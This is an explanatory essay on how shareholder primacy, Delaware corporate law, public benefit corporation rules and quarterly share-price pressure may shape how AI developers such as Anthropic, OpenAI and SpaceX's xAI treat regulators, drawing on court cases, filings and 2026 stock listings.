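# How shareholder primacy and quarterly growth pressure shape AI developers' behaviour toward regulators

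## The argument and the companies it concerns

Shareholder primacy is the view, and in part the legal rule, that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Critics of the AI industry often use it to explain why developers of advanced AI models resist laws on the safety of those models. They argue that executives answer to investors who want growth every quarter, and that a rule that delays a product or makes it more expensive threatens that growth. On this view, it makes little difference whether the executives sincerely worry about the technology. Several developers have adopted corporate structures that might weaken investors' control, including extra votes for founders, a legal duty to balance profit against a public benefit, and a trust or foundation with power over the board.

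Two of these developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought his AI developer, xAI, and then raised $75 billion in June by selling shares to the public, at that point the largest such sale on record, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). In November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has postponed its listing.

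### Shares, boards, listings and quarterly reports

A share is part ownership of a company. It normally carries a claim on the company's money, through dividends and the price at which the holder can sell it, and a vote, chiefly on who sits on the board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them, so shareholders of a large company have indirect control over how it is run. A company can allocate votes separately from financial claims, and most of the big AI developers do.

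A private company's shares belong to founders, staff and investors who negotiated their purchase. When a company lists its shares on an exchange such as Nasdaq, anybody can buy them and the price changes throughout the trading day. Before listing, the company files a prospectus (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, describing its business, its risks and who controls it. Once listed, it must publish accounts every three months.

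SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers the three months to 30 September, is one such quarterly report and is about sixty pages long. It opens with unaudited accounts comparing the quarter with the same quarter of 2025, followed by management's discussion of the results and then sections on lawsuits and risks. SpaceX lists the subjects of its forecasts, which include future revenue, computing capacity and "the implementation, interpretation, and impact of applicable current or future regulations". Analysts publish their own estimates before each report, and the share price often drops when a company falls short of them. Quarterly pressure is the resulting push on executives to meet those estimates.

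### Friedman's version

The economist Milton Friedman gave shareholder primacy its best-known form in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He described a corporate executive as an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. He argued that an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law requires and the company's own interest justifies is spending other people's money on a public purpose, which he regarded as taxation by someone no voter had chosen. He also doubted that such spending could last, since the stockholders could fire the executive, or new owners could after the share price fell.

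Shareholder primacy combines a moral claim, that executives ought to serve the owners, with a prediction that those who don't will lose their jobs. The argument about AI companies depends only on the prediction, and some people who make the argument reject the moral claim.

Friedman made an exception for the individual proprietor, who may spend his own money as he likes. The hope that a different kind of owner would behave differently rests on the same idea. But a founder who holds most of the votes and only part of the shares is neither Friedman's proprietor nor his hired executive, because nobody can fire him, yet much of the money he spends belongs to others.

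Friedman also expected business to keep to "the rules of the game", but he did not discuss executives who spend the owners' money on changing those rules. If profit is the aim and a bill would cost the company a billion dollars, spending a few million to defeat it looks like good management. So a doctrine that leaves social problems to government also gives companies a reason to influence the government. Friedman did not think executives saw their interests so clearly. He complained that many businessmen were calling for wage and price controls, which he thought would destroy the market system, and he blamed a "suicidal impulse".

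### The argument today

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, where most large American companies are legally based, extends the argument to lobbying. He blames the large funds that invest ordinary people's savings. Their managers press companies to deliver returns "right now or face replacement", even though the savers lose out as taxpayers and consumers when companies push costs onto society. Companies then spend money on politics, which the Supreme Court made much easier in its 2010 *Citizens United* ruling. In Strine's view, technology and AI managers face the same investor pressure as everyone else, and they profess ethics in public while covertly undermining regulation. For the claim that they undermine regulation, he relies on reports from 2023 about big technology companies fighting child-safety and privacy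 bills, and he does not cover developments after the summer of 2024. These reports are decent evidence of the sector's habits but provide very little evidence about laws on advanced AI.

Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong puts it more bluntly in *AI companies are just companies* (April 2026). He argues that AI companies will maximise shareholder returns up to the limits of the law, and will put profit ahead of their own principles whenever the two conflict. He notes that the largest technology companies planned to invest more than $600 billion in AI that year, and that OpenAI had just raised $122 billion in a single round. Investors supplying that much capital, he argues, want a high return and will push aside executives they find too cautious. He predicts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic will lose his job if he balances safety against competition in a way that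 displeases investors. Armstrong does not discuss lobbying, so readers have to infer the link between pursuing profit and fighting regulators.

His most telling example is OpenAI, which has no listed shares. When the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed internal targets for sales and users, the story moved the whole Nasdaq, and OpenAI quickly put out a statement calling it "clickbait". Investors' expectations evidently affect private developers too, so going public may change less than the argument suggests.

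According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, written around the time of the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the pressure comes from pay. Executives, directors and key staff hold stock options, so they profit personally when the share price rises. Even founders whom nobody can dismiss get richer or poorer with the share price.

### Five links

Together these versions make a chain of five claims. The explanation needs all of them, and different evidence bears on each.

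1. Directors serve shareholders. If so, statutes and court rulings should give shareholders a way to punish directors who put something else ahead of returns. Judges who mostly leave directors' decisions alone would weaken the claim as a matter of law, as would a legal form that tells directors to weigh other interests. It could still hold in practice wherever shareholders can vote directors out.
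2. Shareholders want growth soon. Studies that catch executives giving up valuable long-term projects to hit a quarterly target would support this, especially if listed companies do it more than similar private ones. The AI boom is awkward evidence. Investors who finance $600 billion of spending in a year are plainly willing to wait for profits, though they may be much less patient about revenue and users.
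3. Regulation threatens growth. Share prices that fall when a bill advances would help to confirm it, and so would compliance costs that are large beside a developer's revenue. The claim fails for any rule that costs a big developer little, or that hurts its smaller rivals more.
4. Executives therefore resist regulation. Examples of resistance are not enough, because the word that needs testing is "therefore". Resistance should grow with the expected cost of a rule and with the executives' exposure to investors. If companies with little exposure resist just as hard, the cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in fear of losing a race to a rival or to China.
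5. A different ownership structure would weaken the pressure. The natural test is to compare developers with different owners on the same bill. There are few developers to compare, however, and founders who set up a safety trust presumably cared about safety beforehand, so any difference might come from the founders and not the trust. It would also count against the claim if such companies gave up their social aims over time under market pressure, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call amoral drift.

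### Who disputes it

Most objections are to a single claim in the argument, and nearly all of them involve Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that regulation is good for Anthropic's business because Amodei's warnings and calls for a larger government role conveniently crush his competition. Amodei's record also conflicts with the idea that executives under investor pressure resist rules. Fortune has reported that he called for more legislation and, in a June 2025 op-ed, criticised a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development days after filing confidentially to go public, which is odd timing for a company anxious to please investors. However, the suggestion depended on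 global peers agreeing and on some means of enforcement, so Anthropic gave up nothing just by making it, and critics have long called such statements "doom marketing".

Other writers doubt that ownership structures can do what their designers hope. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raises the concern that Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against a public benefit could lead some investors to discount the shares, in which case the lower price would renew the pressure from shareholders. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, blames the system rather than the people or the products, and proposes public ownership as the remedy if the market rejects the companies.

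### What counts as behaviour toward regulators

A company can welcome regulation in general, fight a particular bill and open its models to government testers, all in the same month. "Behaviour toward regulators" therefore has to cover several kinds of conduct toward lawmakers and agencies:

- lobbying, meaning paid work to persuade lawmakers and officials, whether by the company's own staff, outside firms or trade associations;
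- election spending, including gifts to super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates;
- lawsuits that ask a court to block a rule or strike it down;
- public positions, such as testimony, op-eds and letters for or against a bill;
- disclosure of what the company knows about its models' risks and failures;
- cooperation with testing, above all whether government evaluators get access to a model before its release.

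Public positions cost companies the least and are the easiest to misread. The O'Reilly essay describes an early case in which Altman pleaded for government regulation but suggested that it apply only to future, more powerful models. A company can likewise support a federal law to get rid of stricter state laws, since the federal law may override them (pre-emption). Money spent for or against a specific bill is better evidence of what a company wants than a general call for rules.

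### Who owns the developers

The argument concerns seven American companies above all. The table gives their position in early December 2026.

| Company | Listed or private | Legal form | Who holds the deciding votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google) | Listed | Ordinary corporation | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half of the votes |
| Meta | Listed | Ordinary corporation | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half of the votes |
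| Microsoft | Listed | Ordinary corporation | Many shareholders, at one vote per share |
| Amazon | Listed | Ordinary corporation | Many shareholders, at one vote per share; founder Jeff Bezos has a minority stake |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed since June 2026 | Ordinary corporation | Elon Musk, with about 82% of the votes |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters |
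| OpenAI | Private; listing delayed | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints the board |

The figure for Musk's share of the votes is an estimate that Fortune (2026) took from an amended prospectus shortly before the sale. His voting power comes from a class of shares with ten votes each, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned buyers that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a more unusual split. A single share with no claim on profits gives the seven founders their 50.1%, while trustees with no financial stake in the company choose the majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the prospectus as saying that public buyers "generally will not be able to affect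 the outcome of any matter".

So outside shareholders could readily replace the board only at Microsoft and Amazon. Armstrong picked two chief executives whom investors cannot remove that way. Investors can still put pressure on a company by refusing it more money. Fortune reported before the listing that SpaceX had already pledged more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds to repay debt and pay for radio spectrum, leaving less than $18 billion for its AI build-out. SpaceX still had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, so it does not urgently need more. But a developer that expects to raise more money from investors has a reason to care what they think, regardless of who holds the votes.

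The seven companies also have financial ties to one another, so they make poor independent test cases. Lichtenberg lists Amazon and Google among the business partners that hold Anthropic's non-voting shares, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI.

The new listings are also very recent. SpaceX has published two quarterly reports since its shares began trading. Anthropic (2026) expected trading to start on 19 November when it priced its shares, so almost everything it has done about regulation dates from its years as a private company.

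## What corporate law requires of directors, in ordinary and public benefit companies

Delaware's judges hold that directors must work in shareholders' interests, but they almost never enforce that duty against ordinary business decisions, which they take to include a company's position on a bill. A board can therefore support a safety rule that would reduce profit with little risk of being found in breach of its duty.

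Delaware law governs Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington and SpaceX in Texas, though many states look to Delaware law when they apply their own.

### Dodge, Revlon and eBay

People who think the law requires profit maximisation usually start with a Michigan case about Henry Ford. In 1916 the Ford Motor Company held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect to earn more than $60 million in the coming year. Ford, who dominated the board, stopped paying special dividends. He wanted to double the company's factory capacity, build an iron smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The price cut meant giving up at least $48 million a year. The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued for a dividend and asked the court to stop the expansion. Ford's testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had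 made too much money and should share it with the public.

Justice Ostrander (1919) wrote in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". He said directors may choose how to pursue that purpose but may not replace it with another. The court ordered Ford to pay a dividend instead of hoarding the cash. But it refused to stop the company's expansion, even though Ford had all but admitted to charitable motives, because businesses often have to plan far ahead and "the judges are not business experts".

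Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence a gratuitous remark, meaning the court did not need it to decide the case. Ford's motives were also less selfless than his testimony suggested. Roe (2021) points out that the company had a very profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash for its new River Rouge factory, so keeping the money could have been good business.

The Delaware Supreme Court went further in *Revlon* (1986), but only for companies that are up for sale. *Revlon in Review* (Terrell, 2024) explains that once a sale has begun or a break-up has become inevitable, directors must stop defending the company and seek the highest price, as "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". Faegre Drinker's guide for directors, *Revlon Duties* (2022, updated June 2026), says the board must take reasonable steps to get that price. An ordinary AI company that had put itself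 up for sale could therefore not accept a lower bid just because the bidder took safety more seriously. This is as close as Delaware comes to requiring directors to maximise returns, and it does not govern how a company that is not for sale should treat its regulators.

The third case concerned craigslist, the classified advertising site, which lets most people advertise free. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later launched a competing site. In January 2008 craigslist's two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, responded with three measures:

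- They staggered the elections to the board, so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself.
- They adopted a "poison pill", which would let other shareholders buy new shares for almost nothing if eBay bought more stock or anybody else acquired 15%. This stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block.
- They issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's holding to 24.9%.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the poison pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. In his September 2010 opinion, Delaware Chancellor William Chandler wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities. But he held that because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." The court cancelled the poison pill and the share issue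 but upheld the staggered board, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

Chandler's ruling is narrower than his sweeping language suggests. Poison pills can keep directors in their jobs at shareholders' expense, so courts apply enhanced scrutiny, which requires the directors to prove that they acted reasonably. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements, and he noted that the two men could preserve its culture for as long as they held a majority. He also wrote that in ordinary cases the court would not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture would eventually benefit stockholders.

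*AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1* observes that the defendants in both Dodge and eBay openly admitted that they were not trying to maximise shareholder wealth, even in the long run, and made no serious attempt to connect their decisions to it. Directors who avoid that admission are far safer. For example, an AI company's board can say that it supports a safety law because a serious accident would ruin the business, and it may well believe this.

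### How courts treat a board that supports a costly rule

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was in the company's interest. It will leave the decision alone if it can find any rational business purpose for it, even if the decision was unwise or unprofitable. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, did not know the relevant facts or acted in bad faith. The directors then have to prove that what they did was entirely fair.

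Disney's dispute with Florida tested the rule on a political question. In 2022 its chief executive, Bob Chapek, publicly opposed a state bill on parental rights in schools that opponents called "Don't Say Gay". The governor had warned the company not to, and the state then moved to take away the special district through which Disney governed the land around its theme parks. Kenneth Simeone, who had owned shares since 1973, demanded internal documents to investigate whether the directors had put their politics ahead of the company.

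A shareholder who asks for documents needs only some evidence of a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law. In Justia's *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that Simeone had not met this standard because he was criticising a business decision and had described no potential wrongdoing. She held that choosing whether to speak on public policy was an ordinary business decision, even when it turned out badly. She also found no evidence that the political dispute had caused the fall in Disney's share price, which an analyst attributed partly to losses from streaming. Gershanik, in *Disney's Victory in "Don't Say Gay" Corporate Records Dispute*, quotes her view that a board may consider attention to stakeholders such as employees "rationally related" to long-term value.

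Will gave two other reasons for refusing the request. The stated purposes belonged to Simeone's lawyers rather than to him, and Disney had already handed over the documents he needed. Still, the case is about as close as Delaware has come to a suit over a company's position on AI legislation. If taking sides in a bitter dispute over schools is ordinary business for an entertainment company, an AI developer should find it easier to defend taking a position on a law about its own products.

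Disney was opposing a bill, and a board that spends heavily to defeat a safety law gets the same deference as one that supports it. A chief executive who says that corporate law requires the company to fight a bill is therefore wrong about Delaware law. Shareholders who want the company to stop fighting can't expect help from the courts either.

### Directors may not break the law for profit

Delaware charters companies only for lawful activity, so directors may not decide to break a law because the profits would exceed the fine. *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (Lipton, 2025) traces how the courts have built on this rule. Shareholders can sue directors for deliberate lawbreaking even if it made the company richer. In a case about the coal company Massey Energy, one judge said, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a 2024 ruling about Meta, repeated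 the principle.

The *Caremark* decision of 1996 extended liability to directors who make no real attempt to monitor whether the company is obeying the law. The judge called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the claim by requiring boards themselves to monitor legal risks that are "mission critical" to the company. Lipton reports that a remarkable number of such suits have since survived motions to dismiss.

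*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) applies *Marchand* to AI. When juries hold companies liable for dangerous product design, user safety becomes a legal risk that a board can't dismiss as ordinary business risk. The example involving an AI developer is *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit alleging that features of a ChatGPT model fostered psychological dependency. The plaintiffs say OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time to launch before a competitor. If a court accepted such facts, shareholders might argue that the board had ignored a warning.

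These duties give safety laws more force. A board can spend money to stop a bill it thinks would hurt profits, but once the bill becomes law, the board must obey it even if breaking it would be more profitable. This makes a strict safety law more expensive for a company that might otherwise have treated fines as a cost of doing business, and so gives the company another reason to oppose the law before it passes.

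### Binding law or a norm

Legal scholars disagree about whether shareholder primacy is a legal duty. Lipton defines it as an obligation on managers to maximise value for shareholders, and she thinks Delaware's judges have become more insistent about it in recent years. The judges have described workers, creditors and other groups as merely means of increasing stockholders' wealth. Strine, then a Delaware judge, similarly argued in 2012 that managers' primary duty is to seek as much profit as the law allows, and that admitting this would make people see how much depends on the law.

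Lipton explains the insistence partly through history. After the Second World War, Americans largely trusted business leaders to run companies for the good of the community. That trust faded after the scandals of the 1960s and 1970s, and shareholder returns became a simple way to judge managers. The doctrine's defenders expected contracts, markets and regulation to protect everybody else. Lipton reads the judges' harsh language as "something like a cry for help", in which they acknowledge that Delaware can't control what companies do to society and that outside regulators must. If she is right, an AI company that cites its duty to shareholders when it fights regulation is ignoring that the case for this duty depends partly on regulation to protect everybody else.

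Other writers deny that the duty exists in any strong form. According to Jalopnik, the late corporate law professor Lynn Stout regarded the famous passage in Dodge as an off-hand remark. An article in Financial History (2022) likewise argues that the decision did not establish profit maximisation as directors' guiding principle. On this view, shareholder primacy is mainly a norm, and board elections, the threat of a hostile takeover and pay in stock lead managers to act as if the law required them to maximise returns.

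The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Lipton accepts that Delaware gives managers great deference, and she attributes the outcome of the Disney case to it. She also notes that many supposed safeguards for shareholders, such as independent board committees, come from federal securities law, stock exchanges or pressure from investors. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a duty that courts rarely enforce should count as law.

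If executives at AI developers put shareholders first because the law requires it, a legal form with a different duty should change how they behave. But if the pressure comes from board elections, takeovers and pay, a new legal form will do little, because all three would remain. The enforcement record favours the second explanation, since directors face very little legal risk outside a sale of the company or a conflict of interest.

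### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors' duties are defined differently from those of an ordinary company's directors. Delaware created the form in 2013, and the rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. Anthropic has been a PBC since 2021 and OpenAI since October 2025.

Section 362 requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document. It defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The benefit can be scientific, medical, educational or technological, among other things, so reducing the dangers of AI would clearly qualify. No official decides whether the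 purpose is ambitious enough.

Directors' central duty, under Section 365, is to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. The section does not rank these interests or set a minimum for any of them. One board could give profit 90% of the weight and another 40%, and both could say they had balanced the three interests.

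The same section protects directors from challenges to the balance they strike. A decision satisfies their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is close to a statutory version of the business judgment rule. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. Directors also owe no duty to members of the public merely because the public benefit, or the company's conduct, affects them. A person harmed by an AI system may still sue under other laws, such as product liability, but can't sue the board for neglecting the company's public benefit.

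Under section 366, the company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must set out the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

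Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares, which a small fund could buy. OpenAI is unlisted, so the full 2% applies. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* values the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about 26% at some $130 billion, which implies that 2% would be worth about $10 billion. Hardly anyone could bring a case except the company's largest investors and the Foundation, which already appoints the board.

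In 2020, Delaware made it easier for a company to become a PBC or to stop being one. Until then, either change needed the votes of two-thirds of the company's shares, and stockholders who objected to a conversion had appraisal rights, meaning that they could have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out. The section on special votes and appraisal appears in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) but not in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020). A simple majority of the shares is now enough for either change, unless the company's certificate requires more.

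The 2020 amendments also gave directors more protection. A failure to balance no longer counts as bad faith or disloyalty where the directors have no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Previously, a company had to write this protection into its certificate. The amendments also extended the ownership threshold in section 367 from suits on the company's behalf to all suits over the balancing duty.

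The public benefit form lets directors support regulation for the public's sake but doesn't require them to. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* makes the same point about the corporate form in general, which it says "confers discretion without directing its exercise".

### One safety law, two kinds of company

Suppose an AI developer makes $10 billion in profit a year, and its board endorses a bill that would require outside testing of new models. The finance department expects the law to cut profit by 2%, or $200 million. The bill passes, and a shareholder sues the directors.

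If the company is an ordinary Delaware corporation, the shareholder could sue with a single share. Because the harm is to the company, the shareholder would normally sue on its behalf, in a derivative suit. The shareholder must first persuade the court that the board can't fairly decide whether the company should sue, usually because most of the directors are implicated. The court would then apply the business judgment rule. The directors would show that they had read the cost estimate and had no stake in, say, a testing firm that stood to gain from the law. They would also need a rational business purpose, and could point out that the law binds competitors too, that it might prevent an accident that would bring harsher rules, and that customers may trust tested products more. The court would not try to calculate whether these benefits are worth $200 million. The shareholder would almost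 certainly lose, probably before trial.

The result becomes less certain if the board's minutes record that the law will never benefit shareholders and that the directors support it purely for humanity's sake. Admissions like this hurt Ford and craigslist. Even then, the shareholder would have trouble getting a useful remedy from a court, which can't repeal the law or easily determine how much the company's endorsement helped it pass. The practical effect is on what directors say, since a careful lawyer would have them explain every public-spirited decision in terms of long-term value.

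In a PBC, the shareholder must first meet the ownership threshold to sue. The directors can then defend the endorsement by saying they accepted a 2% loss in profit to make the technology safer, because the statute requires them to weigh that trade-off. They must still be informed and free of conflicts, but they don't need to justify the decision by its long-term returns. The shareholder would again be expected to lose, with even less chance of winning than in an ordinary company.

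If the PBC's board instead spent $20 million to defeat the same bill, members of the public couldn't sue over how it balanced profit against the public benefit. A shareholder with enough stock could argue that the directors had neglected the public benefit, but the directors would reply that the bill was badly drafted, or that it would slow down a careful company and help a reckless one. Reasonable people hold such views about most AI bills, so the directors would win this case too. The PBC form matters mainly to boards that already want to put safety ahead of some profit and to say so without legal risk.

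PBC status could matter more in a sale. Section 365 contains no exception for sales, so a PBC's directors have a good argument that they may weigh a safer buyer against a higher bid, which *Revlon* would not allow in an ordinary company.

### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has its own version of the form. The company's stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. On paper, Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's, requiring the company to have an outsider assess its impact every year and to publish a report.

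xAI gave up the status in May 2024, after about a year. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relies on records that the company filed with Nevada's secretary of state. At the time Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its charitable mission. Hardly anybody noticed the change. A year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Musk's own lawyer described it as a PBC in court filings that same month, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion. CNBC also found that xAI had never published the impact reports that people expect of such a company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that uncovered the filings, accused xAI of using the status for publicity.

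xAI's case is good evidence that a determined owner can drop public benefit status without much trouble, and that a reporting duty does little when nobody checks whether the reports appear. It is weaker evidence about motive, because the filings don't include a reason for the decision and xAI may have wanted simpler paperwork before raising more money. It also doesn't show how easily Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same, because many more people are watching them and each has a governing body whose powers go beyond the public benefit corporation statute.

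### Whether the form changes conduct

The study that comes closest to testing a weaker duty to shareholders covers ordinary companies. Lipton discusses this 2025 paper by Benjamin Bennett, René Stulz and Zexi Wang on Nevada, which amended its corporate law in 2017 in a way they interpret as weakening shareholder primacy. They argue that the governance of Nevada companies then got worse in several respects, including executive pay, board independence and the cost of borrowing, which would suggest that looser duties mostly benefited managers.

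Lipton doubts that the study shows this. The 2017 changes mostly clarified wording, and Nevada had already allowed directors to consider other groups and shielded them from damages except for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing violations of law. The study also found fewer federal securities lawsuits after the change, although a state law can't alter liability under federal law. Lipton's objections are strong enough that the study should carry little weight. Its measures also concern how managers treat investors, so even a sound result would reveal little about how companies treat the public or regulators.

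Public investors will buy shares in PBCs and sometimes vote to create one. In 2017 Laureate Education, which runs universities, became the first PBC to list on a US exchange, and the insurer Lemonade and the online course provider Coursera followed. Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, was already publicly traded when it converted in 2021 with its shareholders' approval. It is harder to tell whether these companies behave differently because they are PBCs, since each chooses its own standards and the law requires it to report only to its stockholders. As with safety trusts, any difference might also come from the founders rather than their companies' legal form.

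Some people closest to the AI companies regard the legal form as insufficient or inconvenient. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) examines OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and proposes that the law require every AI start-up to have a board safety committee. In May 2025 Altman said that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company" (Fortune). A nonprofit would also control the company he was describing, so any reluctance among investors may have had more to do with the nonprofit than with the balancing duty.

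## How quarterly results and share prices reach executives' decisions

Judges rarely punish directors for giving up profit, so investors have to influence companies mainly through the share price and the money that depends on it.

### From a missed forecast to a choice

The consensus is the average of analysts' estimates for a company's coming results. Many companies influence it by issuing guidance, their own forecast for the coming quarter or year. Guidance is voluntary, but once executives announce a figure, investors judge them against it.

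Suppose a company tells investors to expect $10 billion in revenue and then reports $9.7 billion. The missing $300 million matters little by itself, but analysts may take it as a sign of weaker demand and lower their estimates for later years too. The shares can then fall by much more than 3%. The fall reaches executives in several ways:

- Pay. Stock options lose value with the shares, and many executives also have bonuses that depend on revenue or profit.
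- Dismissal. Where shareholders control the board, a long slump can cost the chief executive the job.
- The cost of raising money. To raise $10 billion, a company has to sell 100 million new shares at $100 each, but about 117 million at $86. The existing owners are left with a smaller part of the company.
- Staff. AI developers pay researchers and engineers heavily in shares. When the price falls, rivals can hire them away more easily, unless the company hands out more stock to make up the difference.

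Executives usually feel the pressure before the results come out, because they can see a shortfall coming. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive who has promised customers a product and reserved the computers to run it. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall in the quarter's results. Sharma recommends that before boards approve any launch, they ask the finance chief to work out the effects of a 90-day delay, including those on cash, guidance and pay. A law that required the extra testing would cause the same shortfall, though competitors covered by the law would have one too.

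### How a short delay can cost more than the lost sales

A standard formula for the value of a share is

price = cash flow / (r − g)

where the cash flow is what the company will generate per share next year, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect the cash flow to grow for ever. Investors require a higher r from a riskier company.

In this invented example, a company will generate $3 per share next year, investors require a 10% return (r), and they expect 7% annual growth (g). A share is therefore worth $3 / (0.10 − 0.07) = $100. If investors lower g to 6.5%, the price becomes $3 / 0.035 = $85.71, a drop of about 14%. With a billion shares, the company loses $14.3 billion in market value.

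The company now delays a launch by three months for safety tests, which costs it $1 billion in sales and $300 million in cash. The effect on its value depends on what investors conclude from the delay.

| What investors conclude | r | g | Value of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (no delay) | 10% | 7% | $100.0 billion |
| The company has lost $300 million once | 10% | 7% | $99.7 billion |
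| The company will grow more slowly | 10% | 6.5% | $85.7 billion |
| The company is less risky than they thought | 9.8% | 7% | $107.1 billion |

The last two rows leave out the one-off loss. If investors lower their growth forecast, shareholders lose about 14 times the lost sales and 48 times the lost cash. Even a one-in-ten chance of that reaction costs them an expected $1.4 billion, nearly five times the lost cash. An executive paid in stock therefore has a reason to avoid delays that would barely affect the accounts.

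The formula exaggerates the danger, because a sensible investor wouldn't conclude from one three-month delay that a company will grow more slowly forever. The formula also stops working when g reaches r, so nobody could apply it directly to a company growing as fast as Anthropic. But when most of a company's value lies in the distant future, small changes in expectations do move the price a lot. Even an investor who plans to hold the shares for twenty years has a reason to react to one quarter's results, because they help predict later ones. A sharp fall after a missed forecast is therefore weak evidence that shareholders are impatient.

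A real case came on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have decided that the company was less risky, as in the last row of the table, or that six weeks was too short to matter. They may also have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's trading can't show which explanation is right, but it does count against the idea that a delay always lowers the share price.

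### The private-company version

A private company has no daily share price, but it negotiates a valuation with investors each time it raises money. Some companies also let staff sell shares to outside investors between funding rounds. Executives and employees waiting to sell their shares then need to show growth in time for the next round or sale.

Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold in its last year as a private company. It was worth $183 billion when Fortune profiled it in December 2025. By May its annualised revenue, a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, had reached $47 billion, according to Fortune (2026). It then raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. That is about twenty times its annualised revenue, so at the same ratio each additional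 $1 billion of yearly sales would add about $20 billion to the valuation. Some employees had already sold part of their holdings privately, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

Amodei told Fortune in the December profile, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". Chief executives commonly want this, and his company had no public shareholders at the time.

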